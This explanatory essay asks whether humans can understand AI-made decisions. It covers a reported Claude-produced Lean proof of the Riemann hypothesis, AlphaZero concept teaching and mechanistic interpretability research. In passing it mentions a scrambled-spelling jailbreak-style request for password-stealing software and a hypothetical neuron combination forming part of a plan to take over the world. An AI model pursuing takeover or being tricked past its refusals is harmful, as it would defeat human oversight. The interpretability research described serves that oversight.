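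McGinn thinks people are incapable of understanding how the brain produces consciousness. He doesn't think there is anything supernatural about it, and a theory can be true even if no human can grasp it. He admits that this limit is at first only a possibility, and that centuries of failure don't prove it. His further argument, about how little looking inward reveals about the brain, is specific to consciousness and doesn't apply to a neural network. He also concedes that an earlier claim of this kind now looks wrong. In the 17th century, the philosopher John Locke concluded that people could never have a true science of matter.

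Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, considers it a truism that human understanding has limits. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our genes to both enable and limit the mind in the same way. Rats never learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much you train them, because they lack the concept. People can't navigate like ants and bees, though he notes that we can sometimes match them with instruments.

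Chomsky is probably right that human understanding has limits, since it would be strange if evolution had given one species a mind without any. But we can't infer from this where the limits are, or whether any AI decision lies beyond them. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so many of their concepts probably have human counterparts. There's less reason to expect this of a system trained on its own games or on raw measurements.

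Chomsky's history of physics suggests what people might do if they reached a limit to their understanding. For Galileo and his successors, understanding something meant being able to picture it as a machine whose parts push on each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, which Newton himself thought was absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists eventually stopped requiring the world to be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it. People might do the same with AI and settle for an intelligible theory that predicts a network's decisions well, even if they still can't understand the network's own workings.

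The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain, much as any computer can simulate any other with enough time and memory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts this idea in its Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle holds that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour if they have enough time, concise explanations, memory aids and tools. In its weak form, it holds that they can understand most of it. Both forms cover only intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", which the paper leaves for future work to define.

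The analogy with computers is limited. Universal computers can run each other's programs, and so can the man in Searle's room, but the dispute is about whether he could come to understand them. Even the strong form covers only what is *important* for behaviour, so it could be true of every AI system while nobody completely understood a single 100% accurate explanation. Deutsch's followers and Yampolskiy could therefore both be right.

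Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to you if you don't know everything about it that matters for knowledge of it. He called it *essentially* opaque if, given the kind of creature you are, you never could. Large neural networks are currently opaque to everyone. If every multiplication matters, they are essentially opaque too, but only because going through them all would take 66,000 years, far longer than anyone lives. If what matters is the concepts a network uses, whether it is essentially opaque depends on whether people can learn those concepts, and the only way to find out is to try to teach them.

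## Have people managed to understand what machines have found?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as computer code. He had produced it with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis was one of the statements mathematicians most wanted to settle, but none of them could follow the proof. The effort to read it is the closest thing yet to a test of incomprehensibility, although a proof shows only why a statement is true, not how Claude arrived at it.

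Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which get rarer as numbers get larger. There are roughly n/log n primes below a large number n, and the hypothesis gives a much more precise idea of how far off such an estimate can be, as the Zagreb mathematician Siniša Slijepčević explained in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. Riemann had found that the size of the error depends on where the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane, equals zero. His hypothesis is that every zero lies on a single vertical line, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers.

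### How computers confirmed the proof

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The code is in Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof must be explicit enough for a program to check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small piece of software called the kernel uses a few logical axioms to check that the proof has no gaps. The kernel can do this without containing any number theory, just as a calculator can check a shop's accounts without any information about what the shop sells.

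Code that passes the kernel's check may still not prove the famous statement. It could prove a slightly different one or assume the hypothesis somewhere along the way, and the kernel itself could have a bug.

Mathematicians checked for all of these within a day. Experts had already written and reviewed a Lean definition of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, and the mathematicians confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran a second, independently written kernel, which accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result relies on. Two other checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups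 confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and one of them took about three and a quarter minutes to check Alpöge's. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

This is stronger confirmation than most published proofs get. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* describes how the audience applauded when Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to fix.

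### Why nobody could read it

The proof's length is part of the trouble. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day without a day off, would take more than 16 years. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages. Many news stories repeated Alpöge's figure of over 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

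But the number of lines is a poor guide to how hard an argument is. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists have understood since the 1990s. Claude evidently produces millions of lines even when a readable explanation exists. Alpöge said that his code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expected most of it to turn out unnecessary.

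The code also lacks knowledge that a human author normally conveys without trying. Someone who works on a theorem for months hits many dead ends and learns which steps are essential and which are routine, and this shows in the paper. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. He wrote that a machine-made proof can pass every check and still lack it.

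The range of mathematics involved is another difficulty. Tao's first impression was that the proof used the full power of modern work in several of the deepest parts of number theory, and the mathematician Filippo Nuccio commented that it seemed to contain nearly everything number theorists had produced in 50 years. Specialists in one part of it may be beginners in the next, including Alpöge, who wrote that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

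The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects angry reactions to this from some of his colleagues. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it at all.

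### Two weeks of rewriting

The general strategy was fairly easy to extract. Slijepčević counted at least ten accounts of the basic ideas within 24 hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes the proof as one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it.

The estimate shows that a running total over the prime numbers up to x stays below a bound only slightly higher than √x over certain long stretches, however far out you go. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the total would have to exceed that bound, so there are no zeros to the right. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so there are none to the left either.

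The hard part is showing that the ceiling holds. Alpöge and Claude build a theta tower, a chain of about √x "theta lifts", or about a thousand when x is a million. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Slijepčević called the tower a very deep logical hole that his team had to dig out layer by layer. In his view, the early accounts covered only the top 15% to 20% of the proof, and the most valuable ideas seem to be at the bottom.

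The short versions all stop before the hard part of the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI models, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality. It doesn't prove that inequality, but reduces it to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that also leaves out one arithmetic bound, as its abstract makes clear. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presented Holtz's six pages as the heart of the discovery in a form people could finally follow. That oversells them, because the missing bound is in the hard part.

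Other people worked on the whole proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two complete accounts in ordinary mathematical language, one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki and one from a project called rh-lean-roadmap. AI wrote much of both accounts.

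| Version | Released | Length | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, Lean code | 20 November | 17.4 million lines | An ordinary mathematical account |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Sernau and colleagues, Lean code | 25 November | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | An ordinary mathematical account |
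| rh-lean-roadmap, written account | By early December | 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |
| Naskręcki, written account | By early December | 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |
| Holtz's note | 2 December | 6 pages | Proof of one arithmetic bound |

Slijepčević's team in Zagreb also wrote a complete account. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost in the original's messy structure. The team noticed that some key steps rely on theorems by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, which the code had used without naming them. This is a small piece of understanding, because it connects the machine's argument to work people already know.

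In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, thinks no human yet fully understands the proof. Slijepčević says the main elements are already well understood, and that a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, probably over several years. They can both be right. Several years is well within a career, so if Slijepčević's estimate holds up, the proof isn't incomprehensible in Yampolskiy's sense. However, Slijepčević helped write one of the translations, and nobody has yet spent the several years needed to read the whole proof.

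Mathematicians could check a thousand pages and still not see why the theorem is true. Slijepčević thinks the real challenge is to find a shorter and simpler proof that they can grasp intuitively. He believes one exists, and hopes that ideas in the machine's proof will complete several elegant arguments that people had never managed to finish.

### Badly explained, or too long for anyone?

In a series of filmed interviews before the proof existed, mathematicians were asked how they would feel about this very case, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had verified and nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the answers. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that, for him, a Lean proof nobody could read wouldn't be a proof of the hypothesis. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought such a proof would be a great achievement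 even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could divide it up and study one part at a time.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto usefully distinguishes proofs that are badly explained from proofs so complicated that nobody could get through them in a lifetime. Mathematicians would work to understand the first kind, with AI helping them. The second kind would make them surer of something they already believed, but otherwise change little.

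Several AI proofs from 2026 turned out to be of the first kind. In October OpenAI released 377 results at once, including a 49-page proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". This weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but doesn't put them on the line. Radziwiłł called the papers on it horribly written, and a few weeks later he said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Non-specialists would need a longer version, but the specialists the paper was written for could have done without about 99% of its length.

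Something similar happened with a result from August. Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to show that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line. The previous record was just over five-twelfths. The French mathematician Youness Lamzouri spent two hours on a paper that Claude wrote that month, probably on this problem or else on a related one, before giving up. He thought the paper had some merit but was too complicated and wasn't human. By November, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) had given a new proof that builds on two older papers by human mathematicians. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined their methods to get the result 26 years before Claude.

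In May, a counterexample found by AI settled the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample relied on methods from a branch of number theory that people working on such problems didn't normally use, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Will Sawin then found a better proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November that human experts had gone through and understood an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis had posed.

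These cases are encouraging, but they aren't a random sample, because mathematicians are more likely to report condensing a proof to half a page than giving up on one after two hours. Nobody has counted how many of OpenAI's 377 results anyone has understood.

Checking that a formula works is a lot easier than seeing how anyone could have thought of it. In July Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says roughly that if a system of polynomial formulas can be undone near every point, in a particular uniform way, then a single system of polynomial formulas undoes it everywhere. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the counterexample consists of explicit formulas in three variables, of degree 7. Checking that it works is a matter of algebra, but Tao wanted to know more than that and talked the problem through with a chatbot.

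### When the paper and the code disagree

Someone who studies an AI proof can also end up understanding the wrong one. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a month later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the code don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem but the paper contains something else. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

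The kernel checked only the code, so the certificate doesn't cover the paper, and the paper doesn't help anyone understand the code. The long written accounts of the Riemann proof carry the same risk. They may be faithful translations, but no one has reviewed them in full, so a reader can't be sure that any given page describes what the kernel accepted.

Outsiders can't study some proofs because the developers have kept them private. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it.

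Almost on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, which also sets out to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Vakil says that people wrote it without AI. Conrad had spent months examining it, and many specialists preferred to wait before giving an opinion because an earlier attempt of Masullo's had failed. People can follow Masullo's text but don't yet know whether the proof is right, whereas they know Alpöge's is right but can't yet follow it.

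### The four-colour theorem, fifty years on

Mathematicians faced this question earlier with Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Its strategy is easy to explain. Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider the smallest one. Appel and Haken listed a large set of small patterns and showed that any such smallest map must contain at least one of them. For each pattern, a computer then showed that if four colours are enough for a certain smaller map, they are enough for the whole map. Four colours are enough for the smaller map, because the whole map is the smallest that needs five. So they are enough for the whole map too, which contradicts the assumption.

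Confidence in the proof of the four color theorem grew slowly. In the 1990s a second team published a simpler version that used 633 patterns, compared with well over a thousand in Appel and Haken's, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a complete formal proof in Coq, a proof checker that predates Lean. Today nobody seriously doubts the theorem. But the added certainty hasn't brought mathematicians any closer to a conceptually clear proof, which Tao points out they still lack half a century later.

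People could easily leave the Riemann proof to the computer, as they did with the four-colour proof. But they understand all the ideas in the four-colour proof, and the part they can't read is a long routine check. The part of the Riemann proof that people find hardest contains the new ideas, so although it is harder to understand, there is much more to gain from reading it and much less excuse for not trying.

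Some ordinary mathematics already fails Yampolskiy's test of whether a single human can understand it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that there are papers with 20 authors in which each author understands their own part and nobody understands the whole. "And that's fine," he said. In his slides *Lean*, de Moura cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose thousands of pages are too much for any one person to hold in mind. "The real bottleneck in mathematics is not proof. It is comprehension," he writes. He thinks tools such as navigable maps of large theories could ease it.

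The evidence suggests that the Riemann proof is incomprehensible only so far, rather than in principle. In two weeks its code shrank by more than 99%, and complete written accounts of about a thousand pages appeared where there had been none. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist at Queen Mary University of London, had told WIRED that he expected the community, working together, to get a readable version to under 10,000 pages and possibly under 1,000. This progress will probably continue beyond the first week of December.

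Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, notes that as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by searching much further through the possible moves than a person can. If that's right, the proof is hard to read because it is so long and draws on so many fields, not because it uses concepts that human minds can't form.

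However, Claude learned its mathematics from people, so its proofs are weak evidence about whether there are ideas that people can't learn. A system that taught itself would be a better test, and the best examples play board games.

### What Go and chess players learned

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where no strong player normally would, and commentators first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. It won the game and the match, and professionals have since explained the move in ordinary Go terms, as a way of building strength towards the centre that paid off much later.

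Professionals then studied such programs intensively. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues used a strong program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They reported in 2023 that players made better decisions after programs overtook humans, and also tried more moves nobody had played before. Some of this could be copying, because a player can memorise an opening that a program often plays without knowing why it's good, but memorising helps little once the opponent departs from those moves.

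AlphaGo started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, which makes it a better place to look for ideas that people don't have. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in their 2023 study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

The researchers searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that were consistently stronger along the lines of play the program chose than along those it considered and rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, and kept it only if it was new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games. To test whether it was teachable, the researchers trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether this "student" found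 better moves in fresh positions of the same type.

In the last stage, four leading grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied the lines AlphaZero would have played in such puzzles, with no explanation in words, and then solved a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often the second time. The largest improvement was from 0% to 42%, and the smallest was from 38% to 44%, or about one more puzzle.

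This is direct evidence that people can pick up at least some ideas from a machine that never learned from people. But the study was very small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so part of the gain may have come from getting used to that type of puzzle. Choosing the right move more often also doesn't prove that a player could say what the idea was.

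The filter matters even more for Yampolskiy's claim. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts worth teaching, so they discarded every concept that the student network couldn't learn. The discarded concepts are where you would look for something incomprehensible, and no grandmaster has tried to learn them.

Endgame tables, which are much older than AlphaZero, are the strongest candidate in chess for something people can't understand. To make them, computers worked backwards from every possible checkmate and stored the perfect move for every position with only a few pieces left. People can learn some of what the tables contain. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook while a computer defended from such a table. He failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allow, studied the ending, and won the rematch on the 50th move.

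Nobody has managed to understand the longer chess endings. One win with seven pieces on the board takes 549 moves if both sides play perfectly. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through a win of more than 200 moves from an earlier set of tables and concluded that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. Anyone can look up why each move is correct, because the table gives the result of every alternative. In more than 30 years, nobody has found a shorter set of ideas that explains the moves, and nobody knows whether one exists.

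## How much of a network's decision can researchers trace from the inside?

A chess endgame table only stores results, so it contains no method to discover. A neural network usually has far too few weights to store an answer for every possible input, so it must compute its answers by some method, and anyone who has the weights can look for it. Researchers have found the method almost completely for a few very small networks. In large language models, they can trace parts of some decisions, and they disagree about how much of the rest they will ever explain.

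### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability usually starts with a search for features, which are patterns in a network's activity that stand for something. Each layer of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space. If the point lies far along one direction when, and only when, the text is about basketball, that direction is probably a basketball feature. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 went through the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

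Researchers then link the features into a circuit, which shows how earlier features switch later ones on or off until they produce the output. A proposed circuit is a guess at first, because two features can be active together without either affecting the other. To test it, researchers change a feature inside the running network and check whether the later features and the output change as the circuit predicts. This is like deleting the missed payment from the loan application and rerunning the model, except that they delete something the network computed, not something the applicant wrote.

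### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed the inner workings of a small network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. The network used the numbers 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71, where the ordinary sum is 126 and subtracting 113 leaves 13.

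The researchers trained the network only on sums with their answers, without giving it this rule. At first the network memorised them, getting 100% of the training sums right but doing badly on sums it hadn't seen. Much later in training it began to get those right too, which suggested that it had found a general method.

The method, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, is to place every number on a circle and add two numbers by adding their rotations. With 113 numbers on the circle, each step is about 3.19°:

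- 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°.
- The two rotations add up to 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°.
- 13 is at 41.4°, so the answer is 13.

The network can't add the angles directly, because it represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. It uses a formula from school trigonometry instead, $\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$:

$$(-0.997)(-0.692) - (0.083)(-0.722) = 0.750$$

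That is the cosine of 41.4°, and a similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between the answer's angle and 41.4°. For 13 the gap is zero, so the score is 1, the highest possible.

One circle isn't enough in practice, because 14 is only one step further round and scores 0.998. So the network uses several circles, and a step covers a different distance on each. On a circle where one step is 127.4°, for example, 14 scores −0.61. On that circle 16 scores 0.93, because three steps make a full turn plus 22.3°. But different wrong answers score high on different circles, so when the network adds up the scores, 13 comes out well ahead.

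Nanda and colleagues tested this account by measuring the network's errors after deleting every circle they considered unimportant, and again after deleting only the important ones. Both measures changed steadily during training, well before the network suddenly succeeded on unseen sums, so the method was already forming while the network still seemed only to be memorising.

This is about as good as explanations of networks get. One method covers all 12,769 possible sums, and a student who knows some trigonometry can follow it. The explanation still isn't 100% accurate in Yampolskiy's sense, because the trained weights only approximate the formula. The network learned only from sums, not from human writing, yet people could recognise what it was doing. That is a little evidence against the worry that networks use concepts alien to people, though arithmetic is probably the easiest subject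 to test this on.

Similar networks can learn different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that in 2023 Zhong and colleagues found some networks using this "Clock" method and others using one they named "Pizza". A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying. The point halfway between 55 and 71 lies at 200.7°, and all pairs of numbers with the same answer have their halfway points on the same line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can get the answer from the line. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm lies behind the various solutions. Both could be right, depending on how much detail counts as part of the method. But finding the actual steps requires examining the particular network that made the decision.

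### Better understanding, shorter proofs

An explanation of how a network works can be convincing but wrong. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a strict test, in which researchers use the explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right.

The experiments used small networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. If you don't understand such a network at all, you can still prove how accurate it is by running it on every input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63. If you know that one part of the network finds the largest number and another part copies it to the output, you can check each part separately, with far fewer calculations. The researchers compared proofs based on different amounts of understanding and found preliminary evidence that more understanding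 makes the proof shorter.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method that grades an explanation on accuracy and simplicity. A program uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate the lowest accuracy the network could have. An inaccurate explanation gives a weaker guarantee, and a complicated one makes the calculation longer. The method therefore measures the trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility, though a short calculation isn't always easy for a person to understand.

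The main obstacle is what the 2024 paper calls structureless errors. A trained network deviates from the neat method in many small ways that have no visible pattern, and a proof has to allow for all of them going wrong in the same direction. If there are 1,000 deviations of 0.01 each, the proof has to assume the worst case, a total of 10. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. Over several steps of calculation, the worst cases compound until the guarantee is of little use. The paper suggests settling for guarantees about the typical case instead. It also acknowledges that its networks had only one layer and lacked the neuron layers of larger models, and that the proofs gave no really new insight into these networks.

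### Tracing one answer in a large model

In larger models, the first difficulty is that many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to get around this by training a second network to imitate the neuron layers of the first, using up to 30 million features for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about 235 of these features are active on any one piece of text, which makes each one easier to label. For a given prompt, the researchers can then draw an attribution graph showing which features contributed to which others, and finally to the answer.

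The substitute is a rough copy of the original model. For a small 18-layer model, it predicted the same next piece of text as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The error in reproducing the neurons' output was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes". This makes the output match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

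Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 is one of the clearest cases of a decision traced from the inside. One path through the graph estimates the rough size of the answer, around 92. Another path uses only the last digits, where a feature that is active for a 6 and a 9 promotes answers ending in 5. The two paths combine near the end to give 95. This method differs from both the way schools teach addition and the way the model describes its own work.

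To test the graph, the researchers reversed the value of the feature for "ends in 6". The model confidently answered 98, which kept the rough size of the original answer but ended in the digit you'd get from 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 you'd expect if the model were using the last digit of 6 + 6. So the graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but it didn't reliably predict the new digit.

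One research team got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they had traced only a small fraction of what the model did. The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, so they kept only the most influential parts. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show how this cutting affects the completeness score, which is roughly the share of the influence on the important nodes that the graph accounts for.

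| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is Yampolskiy's trade-off between completeness and comprehensibility in a real model. The trade-off is fairly mild here, because cutting more than three-quarters of the nodes lowers the score by only 0.17. But the 236-node graph is still incomplete, and it explains one small piece of text in one answer.

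### What the graphs leave out

One systematic gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention, the mechanism by which a language model selects which earlier words to use. In one example, the model chooses the year World War II ended from three options and correctly answers B, for 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

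When someone asked the model for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Safety researchers care most about prompts like this one, where somebody is trying to trick the model, but the substitute works worst on them because they look so unlike ordinary text.

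The substitute's features don't always match what a person would call one concept, either. The team found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They also can't be sure that the substitute works the way the model does. When they changed a feature, the predicted and actual effects were similar one layer later, but the gap between them grew with each further layer, much as the structureless errors do in the proofs.

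*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that in 2024 and 2025 different teams were making feature maps of the same AI and getting different results, and that a feature labelled "God" could be active on text with no logical connection to God. Some of the usual quality scores were also unreliable for judging whether a feature reflected something a network had learned, because similar features turn up in networks with random weights.

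### Back to the neurons in 2026

Much of the 2026 work goes back to the model's own neurons instead of using the substitute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that small circuits exist among these neurons. *ADAG* (2026) builds on it with a program that traces a circuit, groups the neurons that play a similar role and writes an English description of each group. A year earlier, Ameisen and colleagues had grouped by hand because no automatic method was good enough, and they generally found human-written labels more reliable.

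People mislabel features too. The Anthropic team at first thought the feature for "a 6 and a 9" was for sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because addition is simple enough to check every case, and they wondered how much worse the mislabeling must be for dozens of slightly different features about refusing requests.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) searches Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, for groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. It found thousands of groups. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests for both necessity, meaning the behaviour depends on the group, and sufficiency, meaning the group can produce it without the other neurons. Both tests applied within a single layer, so even a pass explains only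 one stage of the computation. The behaviours included grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. The other 89.7% of prompts may still be explainable using larger groups or several layers.

The biggest claims came from Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, in an essay published on 15 October. In 2020 he helped popularise the idea of jumbled neurons with the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

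Cammarata then went back to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7% of them. With the help of modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the newer Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one side of a neuron's range, since a neuron can mean one thing when its value is positive and another when negative.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%.

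These figures don't mean that he can explain 90% of the model's decisions. As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture". He also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, could be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

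The gap between 90% and 0.01% mostly reflects the difference between labelling a network's parts and understanding what they do together. Suppose every neuron in GPT-2 XL had a correct ten-word label. At 238 words a minute, you could read all the labels in about 27 eight-hour days, but you would still need to know how the parts combine in a model with about 1.5 billion weights.

Researchers also disagree about whether models become harder to understand as they grow. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen. Cammarata thinks size helps, because larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. His audits are preliminary, and he promised a technical paper with the details. If he is right,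 independent teams should be able to label a larger share of neurons in larger models, which is fairly easy to check.

### Is there always a reason to find?

If Yampolskiy is right, researchers will never be able to trace part of the remainder. Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the field's founders, has similarly suggested that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

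The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* is more optimistic about whether explanations exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that every outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would assume that there was a reason, even if nobody could prove it.

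The center makes this precise using logic circuits, which are networks of simple operations on bits and are unrelated to the circuits of features above. It considers a circuit $C$ that maps each string of $3n$ bits to a string of $3n$ bits and is reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit has property $P(C)$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

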